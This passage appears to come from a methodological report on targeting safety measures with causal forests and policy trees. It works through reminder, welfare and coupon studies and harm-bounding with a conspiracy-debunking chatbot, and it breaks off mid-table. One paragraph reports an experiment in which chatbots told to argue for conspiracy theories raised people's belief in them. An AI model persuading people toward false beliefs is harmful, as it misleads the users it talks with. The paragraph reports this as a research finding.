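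Prior familiarity with the topic was the only trait that remained significant after this correction, and only for closeness in the comparison with unrelated writing. This was true in both trials. Each additional standard deviation of familiarity lowered the effect by 0.36 in the science trial (q ≤ 0.001) and by 0.27 in the satellite trial (q = 0.021). No trait remained significant for policy support.

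The familiarity result is credible because Ashkinaze and colleagues had predicted it and it appeared in both trials. Most of the other coefficients did not carry over from one trial to the other. The researchers had planned to combine the trials in a single forest but decided against it after comparing the two sets of coefficients, whose correlation ranged from −0.41 to 0.54 depending on the outcome and comparison.

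Attitudes to AI had no significant coefficient in any of the eight projections, so the trials found no sign that the effect varied with those attitudes. But a message that failed equally for everybody could produce the same result. To find out whether the system worked for people who dislike AI, the researchers estimated the effects on closeness in that group alone, and all the estimates were clearly positive.

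### Why story length should not be in the forest

The forests for the comparison with unrelated writing also included four features of the writing itself: the number of suggestions a participant received, the length of the story, the share of suggestions the participant accepted, and the share of words that came from the AI. The system recorded all four while people were writing, after random assignment, so the assignment could have affected them.

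An invented example shows what can go wrong. Half the participants are worriers, who rate the closeness of the risk at 7 out of 9 whichever story they write. The other half always rate it at 5. The system therefore has no effect on anyone.

| | Closeness after either task | Story about the risk | Story about a celebrity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worriers | 7 | long | short |
| Others | 5 | short | long |

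Among people who wrote long stories, those who wrote about the risk are all worriers and score 7 for closeness, while those who wrote about a celebrity score 5, so the system seems to raise closeness by 2 points. Among people who wrote short stories, it seems to lower closeness by 2 points. A forest would split on story length and report a large difference in effects, although there is no effect.

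The error can spread to the other traits in the projection. Once story length is included, the age coefficient compares older and younger people who wrote equally long stories. This causes the same problem as adjusting for minutes of use in the ChatGPT trial.

The damage seems small in these trials. None of the four writing features had a p-value below 0.18. For the average participant, the projections imply effects on closeness of about 0.85 and 0.91, similar to the 0.80 and 0.90 from simply comparing the groups.

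The familiarity result also holds without the writing features. When Ashkinaze and colleagues split participants by familiarity, measured before the task, the effect on closeness in the science trial was 1.09 among less familiar people and 0.52 among the rest. In the satellite trial it was 1.22 and 0.62. No similar analysis supports the results for age and emotional distress in the same forests, and neither remained significant after the correction.

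An evaluator of a safety measure will often be tempted to make the same mistake, because logs contain a lot of behaviour from after the invitation, such as session length, number of messages and clicks on the warning. The forest should use only information from before the invitation.

### An important trait need not be a cause

Forest software usually also reports "variable importance". In grf, this measures how often the trees split on a trait and how near the top those splits are. Patinier, Bénard and Törnqvist (2026), in *Explaining Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Causal Forests and the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, note that such measures can favour traits with many possible values and underrate yes-or-no traits. For example, a tree can split on age in dozens of places but on "has used the service before" in only one.

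Some trait will rank first even when effects don't differ. In DISCOVER, the trait ranked most important for standard feedback was how much participants believed that treatment could help them. Klee and colleagues then put the top four traits into a best linear projection. Each additional point of belief in treatment, on a scale from 0 to 10, went with a response to feedback that was worse by 0.47 symptom points (p = 0.03), and they mention a "potentially detrimental role" in the abstract.

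This is weak evidence, because the projection used the training half, where the forest had singled out that trait, and tested three other traits at the same time. Taken literally, the estimate means feedback would do 4.7 points more harm to someone with complete faith in treatment than to someone with none. A difference that large should have helped the forest rank people in the test half, but the ranking failed there.

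Correlated traits cause another problem. In the data on soldiers, Sverdrup and colleagues projected the effect onto four measures of earlier symptoms, such as anxiety and signs of post-traumatic stress. Each measure was significant alone, but none was when all four were included, and the coefficient for total symptoms changed sign. The measures overlap so much that the data can't show which one matters.

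Even a solid result such as the one for familiarity doesn't show that familiarity changes the effect. People who already knew about the topic may have felt close to it from the start, which would leave them less room to move up a nine-point scale. They may also follow the news more or trust experts more. Random assignment makes the estimated effect within each group causal, but researchers didn't randomly assign familiarity. To test whether familiarity changes the effect, they could give a random half of participants a short briefing on the topic first and see whether the story then has a smaller effect.

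An operator who only wants to decide whom to invite can often ignore the distinction, since a trait that predicts the response is enough. The distinction matters when the operator wants to redesign the message or use the pattern for a different group of users.

### Carrying the tests over to an instrumental forest

When people can decline the measure, an evaluator can let W stand for the offer and apply all these tests to the offer's effect. This is the simplest option and the right one for deciding whom to invite. But it doesn't separate differences in how people respond to the measure from differences in who takes it up.

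For the complier effect, the best linear predictor test becomes an instrumental regression. Let Z be 1 for people who got the offer, p the chance of getting it, and W now 1 for people who used the measure. The prediction S comes from an instrumental forest grown on other data. The analyst fits

Y = α + β₁W + β₂W(S − S̄) + error,

and uses (Z − p) and (Z − p)(S − S̄) as instruments for W and W(S − S̄). If p is the same for everyone, the result is the best straight-line fit of the complier effect on the prediction, with each group counting in proportion to its compliers. β₂ has the same meaning as before. β₁ equals the LATE if S̄ is the average prediction among compliers.

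The projection and the ranking curve need a new score, one whose average among people with the same traits is their conditional complier effect:

Γ = τ(X) + [(Z − p) / (p(1 − p))] × [Y − m(X) − τ(X)(W − w(X))] / take-up(X).

Here τ(X) is the forest's prediction, m(X) is the expected outcome, and w(X) is the expected rate of use. Both m(X) and w(X) are averaged over people with and without the offer. The analyst can then regress Γ on traits or average it along the ranking, as before.

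Dividing by take-up makes these scores very noisy. If 25% of uninvited members of Group A seek help and take-up is 30%, m(X) is 0.265 and w(X) is 0.15. A member who accepts the invitation and then seeks help therefore gets a score of 0.1 + 2 × 0.65 / 0.3, or about 443 percentage points. At a take-up of 5%, the same member would get about 2,610 points. A few such people can determine the slope of a projection or the top of a ranking curve.

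The curve's baseline also changes. The scores average to the population-weighted complier effect, which is +4 points in the original example, so the curve for Group A is at 10 − 4 = 6 points instead of 3.

An evaluator should therefore test whether the offer's effect, take-up and the complier effect differ between groups, and report all three results. If the offer's effect and take-up both differ but the complier effect shows no clear difference, the groups may differ mainly in how many people accept. In that case, a better invitation might do more good than a different safety measure.

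## Student-aid reminders: choosing whom to reach with a policy tree

An operator that knows people respond differently to a measure still has to decide who should get it. Many organisations give priority to the people at highest risk, because old records are enough to identify them and no experiment is needed. A trial of reminders to college students in New York shows how badly this can work. A policy tree is one way to use experimental data to decide instead.

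### The reminder experiment

American students apply for federal financial aid on a form called the FAFSA, which they have to renew every year. In 2017 and 2018, the City University of New York and the organisation ideas42 tested whether reminders would get more community-college students to renew by a priority deadline of June 30. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analysed the results for more than 53,000 students who had not renewed by February.

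The control group got the college's usual emails. The treatment group also got emails and texts that linked to the form, gave the financial-aid office's opening hours, and warned that students who didn't renew would probably pay more for college the next year. Students could ignore these messages or cancel the texts, so the trial measured the effect of sending reminders, whether or not students read them.

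In 2017, half of the 25,167 participating students at three colleges got reminders. The reminders raised the share who filed on time from 37% to 43%, an increase of 6.4 percentage points (standard error 0.6). In 2018, with 40,638 students at five colleges, the increase was 12.1 points.

Athey and colleagues then grew a causal forest of 3,000 trees to see who responded most. It passed the best linear predictor test in both years, but its predicted differences between students were too large. When the forest used only what the colleges knew before the spring semester, the slope for 2017 was 0.76. The quarter of students with the lowest predicted effects responded least, but the third quarter responded slightly more than the top one, a gap well within the noise. The forest could only roughly separate strong responders from weak ones.

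### Reaching half the students

Suppose the colleges could send reminders to only half of their students. Athey and colleagues used the 2017 data to estimate how many students would file depending on how that half was chosen. They ranked each student with models trained on other students. The figures in the last column, and the filing rates for the random half, the simple model and everyone, were calculated from the published estimates.

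| Who gets reminders | Share filing on time | Share of the full gain | Extra filers per 10,000 students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 36.5% | 0 | 0 |
| The half least likely to file | about 38.5% | under a third | about 200 |
| A random half | 39.9% | 50% | about 340 |
| The half with the largest effects predicted by the forest | 41.2% | 68% (60% to 77%) | about 470 |
| The half chosen by a simple model, described below | about 41.7% | 75% (67% to 84%) | about 515 |
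| Everyone | 43.4% | 100% | about 690 |

Sending reminders to the students least likely to file was considerably worse than choosing students at random. It raised the filing rate among the students reached by about 4 percentage points, compared with 9.4 points for the students the forest chose. Choosing the students *most* likely to file would have worked about as well as the forest, but nobody could have known that before the experiment.

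The gain from targeting is still modest. Athey and colleagues found no sign that reminders discouraged anyone from filing, and reminders are cheap, so reminding everyone was better than any of these rules. Targeting matters more when a measure is expensive or harms some of the people it reaches.

### High risk does not imply high benefit

A risk score predicts a person's outcome without the measure, Y(0). The benefit is Y(1) − Y(0). A model trained only on people who never had the measure contains no direct information about that difference.

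Athey and colleagues suggest that a weak nudge works best on people who are already close to acting. Their simple model expresses this idea with a logistic curve:

chance of filing = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(x) − βT)),

where T is 1 for students who get reminders, α(x) reflects how likely a student with characteristics x is to file anyway, and β is the strength of the reminder, which is the same for everyone. The same push changes the outcome by different amounts depending on where the student starts. With an invented β of 0.4:

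| Chance of filing without reminders | With reminders | Effect, points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 7.3% | +2.3 |
| 50% | 59.9% | +9.9 |
| 90% | 93.1% | +3.1 |

The model did better than the forest because it had much less to estimate. Predicting who files is fairly easy, and the model then needs only one more number, β, to turn those predictions into an effect for each person. In simulations based on the same data, the forest's ranking was better only when the effects varied much more than they seemed to in the real trial.

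Evaluators of safety measures should be careful about borrowing this model, because β is the same for everyone. The predicted effects therefore all have the same sign, so the model can't represent a measure that helps some people and harms others. In the safer-mode example, the estimated β would be close to zero, and the evaluator would miss the harm to Group B. Athey and colleagues also tried a hybrid model that adds the forest's predictions to the logistic curve. It did about as well as the simple model or slightly worse, but it can predict harm for some people and benefit for others.

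Chat services face the same choice when they send a safety measure to users whom a classifier flags as vulnerable. Suppose the classifier flags exactly the members of Group B because their messages are the most distressed. Inviting only these users to the safer mode would lower help-seeking by 12 points among them, or 2.4 points across all users. The classifier could be perfectly accurate about who is vulnerable and still select the people the measure harms.

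Sverdrup and colleagues describe a real case of this kind from psychiatry, involving patients who arrive at emergency departments with suicidal thoughts, a group at high risk by definition. Many observational studies and two small experiments found no average effect of hospital admission on these patients' later suicidal behaviour. A later observational study identified one group that admission seemed to help and another that it seemed to harm. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses an unemployment insurance model whose predictions of how long people would be unemployed were generally unrelated to how much they gained from the services on offer. Athey and colleagues also cite work by Ascarza (2018) on customer retention, in which targeting the customers most likely to leave did considerably worse than targeting by estimated effect.

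High-risk users benefit most from a measure that removes a fixed share of the danger without requiring them to do anything. For example, if a filter blocks half of all scam messages, it prevents 10 frauds per 1,000 users among people with a 2% risk of being defrauded and 1 per 1,000 among people with a 0.2% risk. It is much less safe to assume that high-risk users benefit most from warnings, reminders and redirections, because these work only if the user responds to them.

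### From a ranking to a short rule

In the reminder study, Athey and colleagues ranked students by a score and reached everyone above a threshold, rather than using a policy tree. They also tested the rule "remind students who are still enrolled". This rule has the form of a tree with one question, but they picked the question by inspecting the forest, not by searching over possible trees.

A ranking is hard to explain to users or to review for fairness, because it depends on thousands of trees. A policy tree is a rule that fits on an index card, such as "invite people who joined over a year ago, unless they mostly write at night". Athey and Wager (2017), in *Efficient Policy Learning*, later published as *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2021), show how to choose one. Let π(X) be 1 if the rule selects a person with characteristics X and 0 if it doesn't, and let Γ be the person's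 doubly robust score, as in the refusal study. The best rule is the one that maximises

(1/n) × the sum over all n people of (2π(Xᵢ) − 1) × Γᵢ.

The factor 2π − 1 is +1 for people the rule selects and −1 for everyone else. A rule's value therefore rises when it selects people with positive scores and leaves out people with negative ones.

For the safer-mode invitation, the score Γ estimates the effect of the offer. If 25% of uninvited members of Group A seek help, an invited member who seeks help has a score of about +147 points and one who doesn't has a score of about −53. The scores average about +3 over the 8,000 members of Group A and about −12 over the 2,000 members of Group B. Inviting only Group A therefore gains 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 points per user, while inviting only Group B loses 0.2 × 12 = 2.4. The objective for inviting only Group A is the difference between these two results, 4.8 points.

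Ordinary decision-tree algorithms choose the first question without considering the questions that could follow, which can fail badly. In this invented example, the four kinds of user are equally common, and the table shows the effect of an invitation in points.

| | Writes mostly by day | Writes mostly at night |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New users | −10 | +10 |
| Long-standing users | +10 | −10 |

The average effect is zero among new users, long-standing users, daytime users and night-time users, so a one-step search would find no gain from asking either question. An exhaustive search tries every first question with every pair of follow-up questions, and it would find the rule that invites the two groups who benefit, for a gain of 5 points per user. When Athey and Wager simulated a similar pattern, two-level trees began to find it reliably somewhere between 2,000 and 4,000 observations.

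Exhaustive search quickly becomes slow. With 20 characteristics and 100 possible cut-offs for each, there are 2,000 possible questions. A straightforward search for the best tree with two levels evaluates about 8 million splits, and a third level raises that to 32 billion. *Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning* (2018) therefore provides an exact search for shallow trees and lets users choose an approximate one for deeper trees or larger datasets. *Fast Learning of Optimal Policy Trees* (2025) reports an algorithm nearly 50 times as fast as the original. Two levels are often enough in practice, partly because people can still follow a rule with three questions.

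### Regret

Regret is the gap between the benefit of the rule an analyst chose and the benefit of the best rule available:

regret(π) = V(best rule in the class) − V(π),

where V(π) is the average gain per user compared with reaching nobody. In the safer-mode example, the possible rules are:

| Rule | Gain per user, points | Regret, points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invite Group A only | +2.4 | 0 |
| Invite everyone | 0 | 2.4 |
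| Invite nobody | 0 | 2.4 |
| Invite Group B only | −2.4 | 4.8 |

The "class" is the set of rules the analyst is willing to consider, such as all trees with two levels. Low regret does not guarantee a good rule. If the trees can split only on age, and age is unrelated to membership in Group A or B, the best available rule gains nothing. The analyst could then have zero regret while missing all 2.4 points.

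Athey and Wager prove that, in large samples and under technical conditions, the expected regret of their method is at most a constant times

√(S × d / n).

Here n is the number of people, S measures how noisy the scores are, and d measures how complicated the class of rules is. Halving the bound takes four times as many people. For trees, d roughly doubles with each added level, so adding a level takes about twice as much data for the same guarantee. Because d grows only slowly with the number of characteristics, adding a few more requires little extra data. Athey and Wager also prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case.

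The constant is unknown, so an analyst can't use the formula to calculate a particular tree's regret. The formula is useful in practice because it shows that a good rule does not require an accurate estimate of everyone's effect. Mistakes about people whose effect is near zero add almost nothing to the regret, and the rule only has to get the sign of the effect right for the large groups it separates.

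The earlier theory applied to experiments in which the chances of treatment are known. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) explains that Athey and Wager extended comparable guarantees to data in which those chances are unknown or people partly choose their own treatment. A service that randomises its own invitations knows the chances, but doubly robust scores can still reduce the noise in its estimates.

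Rare outcomes are a particular problem for safety measures. If the outcome is a serious harm that affects one user in 1,000, a trial with 10,000 users will record about ten cases, and where two or three of them happen to occur can determine which tree is chosen. *Policy Learning with Rare Outcomes* (2023) considers several ways to estimate the predictions used to calculate the scores when outcomes are rare. Better predictions help but can't make up for having so few cases, so it may be wiser to build the tree on a more common outcome closely related to the harm.

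### Testing the rule, and splits that change

A tree chosen to maximise a sum of noisy scores will look better on those scores than it really is. Athey and Wager therefore recommend cross-fitting, with the data split into ten folds and each fold used to test a tree chosen on the other nine.

Athey and Wager did this for GAIN, a Californian programme that offered education and help finding work to people on welfare. The data cover 19,170 people in four counties, with income averaged over nine years. Athey and Wager subtracted a cost of $140 per quarter for each person in the programme, roughly the programme's average benefit, so enrolling everyone would have a net benefit of about zero.

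| Rule | Gain over choosing by coin toss, dollars per person per quarter |
| --- | --- |
| Tree with one question | 25 |
| Tree with two levels | 40 |
| Everyone whose effect predicted by the forest exceeds the cost | 40 |

The standard error of each figure is about $14. The published estimates are twice as large because the formula compares a rule with its opposite rather than with a coin toss. The two-level tree did as well as the forest, so in this case using a rule that people can read caused no measurable loss in performance. These figures use the true randomisation probabilities in each county. Without them, the estimates were about a fifth to a third higher, even on held-out data.

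The one-question tree was unstable. When trained on all the data, it selected high-school graduates, but in the ten rounds of testing it selected them six times and people with children four times. An official who saw only the first tree might conclude that education determines who benefits, but a slightly different sample could have led the tree to select parents instead.

A tree's questions can change between rounds while the policy stays much the same, because two different questions can select mostly the same people. An evaluator should therefore check how often each person's assignment changes between rounds. In GAIN, assignments were fairly stable under the two-level tree and less stable under the one-question tree. People whose assignment keeps changing probably have effects close to the cost, and the service can decide about them on other grounds, such as simplicity.

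Repeated testing of this kind evaluates only the procedure for growing trees. To evaluate the particular tree it ends up using, a service needs data that played no part in choosing that tree. The most convincing test would be a second trial in which the service uses the tree to choose whom to invite from a random half of new users and invites nobody in the other half.

### Whom to invite first

An experiment that randomizes offers is well suited to deciding whom to invite, because it tests the invitation itself. Inviting only Group A yields a gain of 2.4 points per user, compared with 0 from inviting everyone, and this result doesn't depend on how the mode would affect people who decline it.

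Suppose the service finds a third group, C, in which the mode raises help-seeking by 15 points among compliers but take-up is only 10%.

| | Take-up | Complier effect, points | Effect of the offer, points | Change in help-seekers per 1,000 invitations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | 30% | +10 | +3 | +30 |
| Group C | 10% | +15 | +1.5 | +15 |
| Group B | 60% | −20 | −12 | −120 |

An instrumental forest would rank Group C first because its compliers benefit most. But an invitation to Group A does twice as much good, so scarce invitations should go to Group A first, then Group C.

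The ranking of the groups can change when something other than invitations is scarce. If a counsellor has to be on call for everyone who switches the mode on, there may be room for only 100 people. Filling those places from Group C would produce 15 additional help-seekers, compared with 10 from Group A, but the service would need to send about 1,000 invitations instead of about 333.

Both kinds of cost fit into one rule. If each invitation costs c and each use of the mode costs k, measured in the same units as the benefit, an invitation is worth sending when

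take-up × (complier effect − k) > c.

Group A stays ahead of Group C until k reaches 7.5 points; above that, Group C is ahead. If use is free, an invitation cost of 2 points would leave a net gain of 1 point in Group A and a net loss of half a point in Group C. An analyst can include such costs in a policy tree by subtracting them from the scores before searching for the best tree.

The estimates apply to a future offer only if it resembles the one in the trial. According to *Identification and Estimation in Fuzzy Regression Discontinuity Designs with Covariates* (2026), targeting an incentive requires data that represent the people the policy will reach and an incentive identical to the one in the data. A rewritten invitation could attract different compliers. Even an unchanged invitation may have a different effect if users learn that an algorithm selected them, since people who took a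 general announcement calmly may resent being singled out.

### On whom to impose it

An experiment with invitations provides much less evidence about making the safer mode compulsory than about inviting people to use it. Athey and Wager's method can use a random offer to choose whom to treat, but only by assuming that people who declined would respond to treatment, on average, like compliers with the same characteristics.

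The consequences of imposing the mode on all of Group A depend on what it would do to the 70% who declined.

| Effect on members of Group A who declined, points | Gain per user from imposing the mode on Group A only, points |
| --- | --- |
| +10, the same as for compliers | +8 |
| 0 | +2.4 |
| −5 | −0.4 |

The trial can't distinguish between these rows. If 25% of the people who declined sought help without the mode, anywhere from none to all of the people who declined might seek help with it, so the effect on them could be anywhere from −25 to +75 points. The effect of compulsion on Group A as a whole could therefore be anywhere from −14.5 to +55.5 points. Inviting more users would not narrow this range.

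Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth (2025), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments*, faced the same problem with bail judges in New York City, who vary in leniency and receive cases more or less at random. They asked what would happen if 90% of the judges had to release as many defendants as the most lenient 10% do. The judges could meet this quota by releasing only people whom no judge had released before, and the data don't show how those people would behave. Kolesár and colleagues could narrow the range of possible answers only by adding an assumption about how often judges disagree, which they based on panels of judges ruling on the same cases.

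A service could gather similar evidence about people who decline by testing stronger invitations, such as a phone call, and checking whether the complier effect falls as more reluctant users accept. If the effect stays near 10 points while take-up rises from 30% to 60%, it becomes more plausible that the remaining 40% would benefit too. Imposing the mode on a random sample would be more direct, but those users would have good reason to object.

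*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) treats the dependence on compliers as a major obstacle to choosing policies from a yes-or-no instrument, because nobody can identify the compliers in a new sample in advance. This is a serious objection to imposing a measure but a much weaker one to offering it, since a service that sends the same invitation doesn't need to know who the compliers are before they accept.

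### Choosing whose benefit counts

A policy tree maximises whatever the analyst puts into the score, and a study of coupons shows how much that choice matters. In *Consumption Stimulus with Digital Coupons*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined coupons that Beijing's government gave to users of a food delivery app in 2022 to support restaurants. The app gave them out first come, first served. The team compared 3,787 people who got coupons with similar people who tried to get one and failed, so the results rely on matching rather than random assignment.

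On average, coupons raised people's own spending by ¥1.80 a day. A causal forest predicted that giving the same budget to the most responsive consumers would more than double the extra spending. Nobody has tried this policy, and the prediction may be too optimistic. The most responsive consumers also tended to be wealthier and to order from large restaurants, while the government particularly wanted to help small ones.

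Chen and colleagues then grew two-level policy trees, giving more and more weight to revenue at small restaurants. At the highest weight, the small restaurants' share of the extra revenue rose from 6% to 10%, while the total fell by 7%. The trees can show how much revenue each choice would lose, but someone still has to decide whether the loss is acceptable. A chat service could likewise give more weight to its most vulnerable users. If it counted each additional help-seeker in Group C twice, an invitation to Group C would be worth as much as one to Group A. It could also limit the number of people harmed, which is the subject of the next section.

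### Protected traits and the fairness objection

A rule should usually not depend on race or gender, but ignoring these traits altogether can distort the estimates. In the pooled GAIN data, 81% of white participants and 76% of the others had access to the programme, and white people in the control group also had higher incomes. Without an adjustment for race, some of that income gap would look like an effect of the programme. Athey and Wager therefore used race and gender to calculate the scores but did not let the tree split on them.

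This does not guarantee that the rule treats the groups alike, because a tree can split on language or time of day and still leave out people mostly from one ethnic group. After choosing the tree, the service should compare invitation rates between groups. If they differ too much, it can restrict the search to trees that keep the rates close.

Equal invitation rates may not be enough either. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhou (2023) argues that when people can decline, the natural measure of fair access is how many people in each group end up using the treatment. In a case study of reminders to renew food assistance, choosing whom to remind purely by expected benefit produced large gaps in access. Among nonwhite recipients, standing to gain more from the benefits was less closely linked to responding to reminders. Zhou recommends examining take-up and effectiveness separately because they call for different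 remedies. Group C needs a better invitation, and Group B needs a different safety measure.

Inviting everyone equally would harm Group B more than other users. In the original trial, the invitation led 120 fewer of its members to seek help. Some people will object that withholding a safety measure from anyone is unfair, but leaving Group B out of the next round protects its members, as long as the service keeps looking for other ways to help this vulnerable group. It can also keep the switch in the settings menu for any members who would benefit.

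The objection is much stronger when a measure helps everyone and the rule leaves some people out because they gain less. Students who were unlikely to file for aid may have the most to lose from missing it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that there can be strong moral reasons to give priority to people at high risk, even if others would benefit more. Athey and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the outcomes of disadvantaged people when choosing a rule, and using the estimates to find out whom the current reminders fail and design something better for them.

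When invitations cost almost nothing, the service can avoid the problem by inviting every group that benefits. The only good reason to leave anyone out is then evidence that the invitation does harm, since leaving people out for efficiency saves almost nothing.

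## The conspiracy-belief chatbot: limiting harm as well as raising the average

A policy tree chooses the rule with the highest average benefit, so it can select a group in which many people end up worse off, as long as more people gain. In *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, the statistician Ying Jin and the political scientist Naoki Egami add a limit on the harm rate. They test their method on data from a chatbot that argues people out of conspiracy theories.

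### The experiment

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into one statement, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"), with 50 meaning "uncertain". The researchers then randomly assigned each person to talk with the chatbot about either an unrelated topic or the conspiracy theory, which the chatbot tried to refute, starting with the person's own evidence. The conversations had three rounds and lasted about eight minutes, and everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

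The debunking conversation lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the unrelated one in the first of two studies (95% interval 13.8 to 19.7), and by 12.3 points more in the second. Belief fell by about a fifth of its starting level in both, and the first study found no rebound after two months. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues report in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* that the approach also works on that narrower set of beliefs.

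*Science* has since published a warning about the article. According to Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error added stray rows to the public data. They released corrected files in September 2026 as a new version of *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The average effect still seems reliable. The corrected files contain 2,044 believers with complete data, compared with 2,190 in the article, and the average reduction remains about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan also told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two separate experiments.

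Costello and colleagues also used a causal forest to look for people on whom the conversation did not work. The predicted average effects for people with different profiles ranged from −20.5 to −6.6 points, so belief fell on average in every subgroup. But some people within a subgroup may still have ended up more convinced than they would have been without the conversation.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans and found that chatbots told to argue for a conspiracy theory raised belief in it substantially. This shows that a persuasive but wrong answer could do damage. It is not evidence that debunking chatbots backfire by accident, because they have the opposite instructions.

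### Why a perfect average still hides harm

Jin and Egami give the example of a treatment that benefits 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount. If each gain counts as +1 and each loss as −1, the average effect is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. Even if a causal forest estimated this average perfectly, a policy tree would assign the treatment to the whole group. The estimate would be the same for a group in which 20% benefit and nobody is harmed.

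In the safer-mode example, splitting users into Groups A and B exposed the harm. Splitting users this way works only when a recorded trait separates the people who gain from the people who lose. Without such a trait, recruiting more users doesn't help, because we still observe only one of each person's two potential outcomes.

### What two success rates imply

For a yes-or-no outcome, we can at least use the data to calculate an upper limit on the possible harm. Jin and Egami count an outcome as a success if the person's belief after the conversation is below 50. In their test data, 27.4% of the people who talked with the debunking chatbot ended below 50, compared with 10.0% of the control group.

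Everyone belongs to one of four types. The two columns on the right show the minimum and maximum harm consistent with these rates.

| Type | Least harm | Most harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Succeeds either way | 10.0% | 0% |
| Helped: succeeds only with the chatbot | 17.4% | 27.4% |
| Harmed: succeeds only without it | 0% | 10.0% |
| Fails either way | 72.6% | 62.6% |

Anyone the chatbot harms would have succeeded without it but fails with it. The share harmed therefore can't exceed the 10.0% who succeed without the chatbot or the 72.6% who fail with it, so the upper bound is 10.0%. The lower bound comes from the average effect. The share helped minus the share harmed must equal 17.4 points, which is possible even if nobody is harmed, so the lower bound is zero. If the chatbot had instead lowered the success rate by 5 points, it would have to have harmed at least 5% of people.

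Writing μ₁ for the success rate with treatment and μ₀ for the rate without it,

max(0, μ₀ − μ₁) ≤ harm rate ≤ min(μ₀, 1 − μ₁).

*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) proves that these bounds are the tightest the data can support. Even with unlimited data, every value from 0 to 10% fits the two success rates equally well.

If a person's two outcomes were unrelated, the harm rate would be 10.0% × 72.6%, or about 7.3%. The true figure is probably lower, because someone who would doubt the theory after chatting about something else would probably also doubt it after hearing the case against it. The experiment can't test this assumption.

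### How user characteristics narrow the range

Kallus calculates the bounds separately for people with the same traits, then averages the results. A hypothetical split of the participants that matches the overall success rates shows how much this can help.

| | Doubters | Firm believers | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of participants | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| Succeed without the chatbot | 82% | 2% | 10.0% |
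| Succeed with the chatbot | 94% | 20% | 27.4% |
| Largest possible harm rate | 6% | 2% | 2.4% |

Only 6% of doubters fail with the chatbot, so it can have harmed at most 6% of them. Among firm believers, only 2% succeed without it, so it can have harmed at most 2%. Averaging over the two groups lowers the upper bound on the share of people harmed from 10.0% to 2.4%.

Accounting for users' traits can also raise the lower bound on the share of users harmed. In the safer-mode example, the invitation has an average effect of zero, which is compatible with no harm. Separating the groups reveals a 12-point fall in Group B, so the invitation must have harmed at least 12% of that group, or 2.4% of all users.

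The range shrinks only if the traits predict outcomes well. In a simulation by Kallus, better predictors narrowed it from 0–50% to exactly 25%. In real data from a French job-counselling experiment, which Kallus also analysed, the recorded characteristics narrowed the range only somewhat. They still showed that moving everyone from private to public counselling would leave some people without a job they would otherwise have had, even though average employment would rise slightly. The bounds don't identify those people, so Kallus suggests starting with the groups whose average effect is negative.

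### Conformal policy learning, step by step

Jin and Egami turn the upper bound into a rule for deciding whom to treat. Their method draws on conformal inference, a family of techniques that compare a new case with held-out cases and remain valid even if the prediction model is poor. The steps below use the invented doubters and firm believers and assume the experiment treated a random half of each group.

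1. **Fit the predictions.** The analyst uses one part of the data to predict each person's chance of success with and without the chatbot. The remaining steps use a separate part, called the calibration data.

2. **Treat harm as a hypothesis.** For each new user, the hypothesis is that the user would succeed without the chatbot and fail with it. The rule treats the user only if there is enough evidence against this.

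3. **Flag everyone who might have been harmed.** Nobody can observe harm directly, so the method uses a proxy label. It flags people who talked with the chatbot and failed, and people who did not talk with it and succeeded. Anyone the chatbot harms, or would have harmed, gets a flag whichever group they were in. Many other people get one too.

4. **Keep the more informative group.** Among firm believers, flagging failures in the treatment group would catch 80% of people, while flagging successes in the control group catches only 2%. The method therefore keeps only the control group's firm believers. For doubters it keeps only the treatment group, where it flags 6% instead of 82%. Jin and Egami call this selective calibration.

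5. **Rank people by benefit per unit of possible harm.** The ranking divides the predicted effect by the predicted upper bound on harm. Firm believers score 18 / 2 = 9 and doubters 12 / 6 = 2, so firm believers come first.

6. **Calculate a p-value and compare it with the limit.** For a new user,

p = (1 + flagged people ranked at least as high as the user) / (1 + all people kept for calibration).

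The rule treats the user if p is no greater than the chosen limit and the predicted effect is positive.

Suppose the analyst keeps 999 people, of whom 900 are firm believers and 99 are doubters. About 18 of the firm believers and 6 of the doubters will have flags. A new firm believer gets p = 19 / 1,000 = 1.9%, and a new doubter gets p = 25 / 1,000 = 2.5%. The rule treats both groups if the limit is 2.5%, but only the firm believers if it is 2%.

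If the experiment did not treat exactly half of the participants, the calculation gives people different weights to compensate.

The guarantee depends on random assignment and on new users coming from the same population as the participants. The flags never miss a person who would be harmed, so counting them can only overstate the number of people harmed. Poor predictions therefore lead to a worse choice of people, but harm still stays within the limit.

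The method limits the share of *all* new users who get the treatment and are worse off for it. With a limit of 2.5%, a rule that treats only 10% of users could harm a quarter of them and still comply. The guarantee also holds on average over possible samples, and it doesn't protect each subgroup, so all the harm could fall on one small community. Jin and Egami note that an analyst can prevent this by running the procedure separately within each group that needs protection, which leaves less data for each.

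### The test on 667 people

Jin and Egami used 40% of the participants to fit the predictions, 40% for calibration and the remaining 667 people for testing. They set the limit at 2.5%. One version of the rule maximises success, as described above, while another treats as many people as possible. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Rule | People treated | Estimated upper bound on harm | Estimated success rate |
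| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treat everyone | 667 | 3.92% (1.11) | 27.4% (2.2) |
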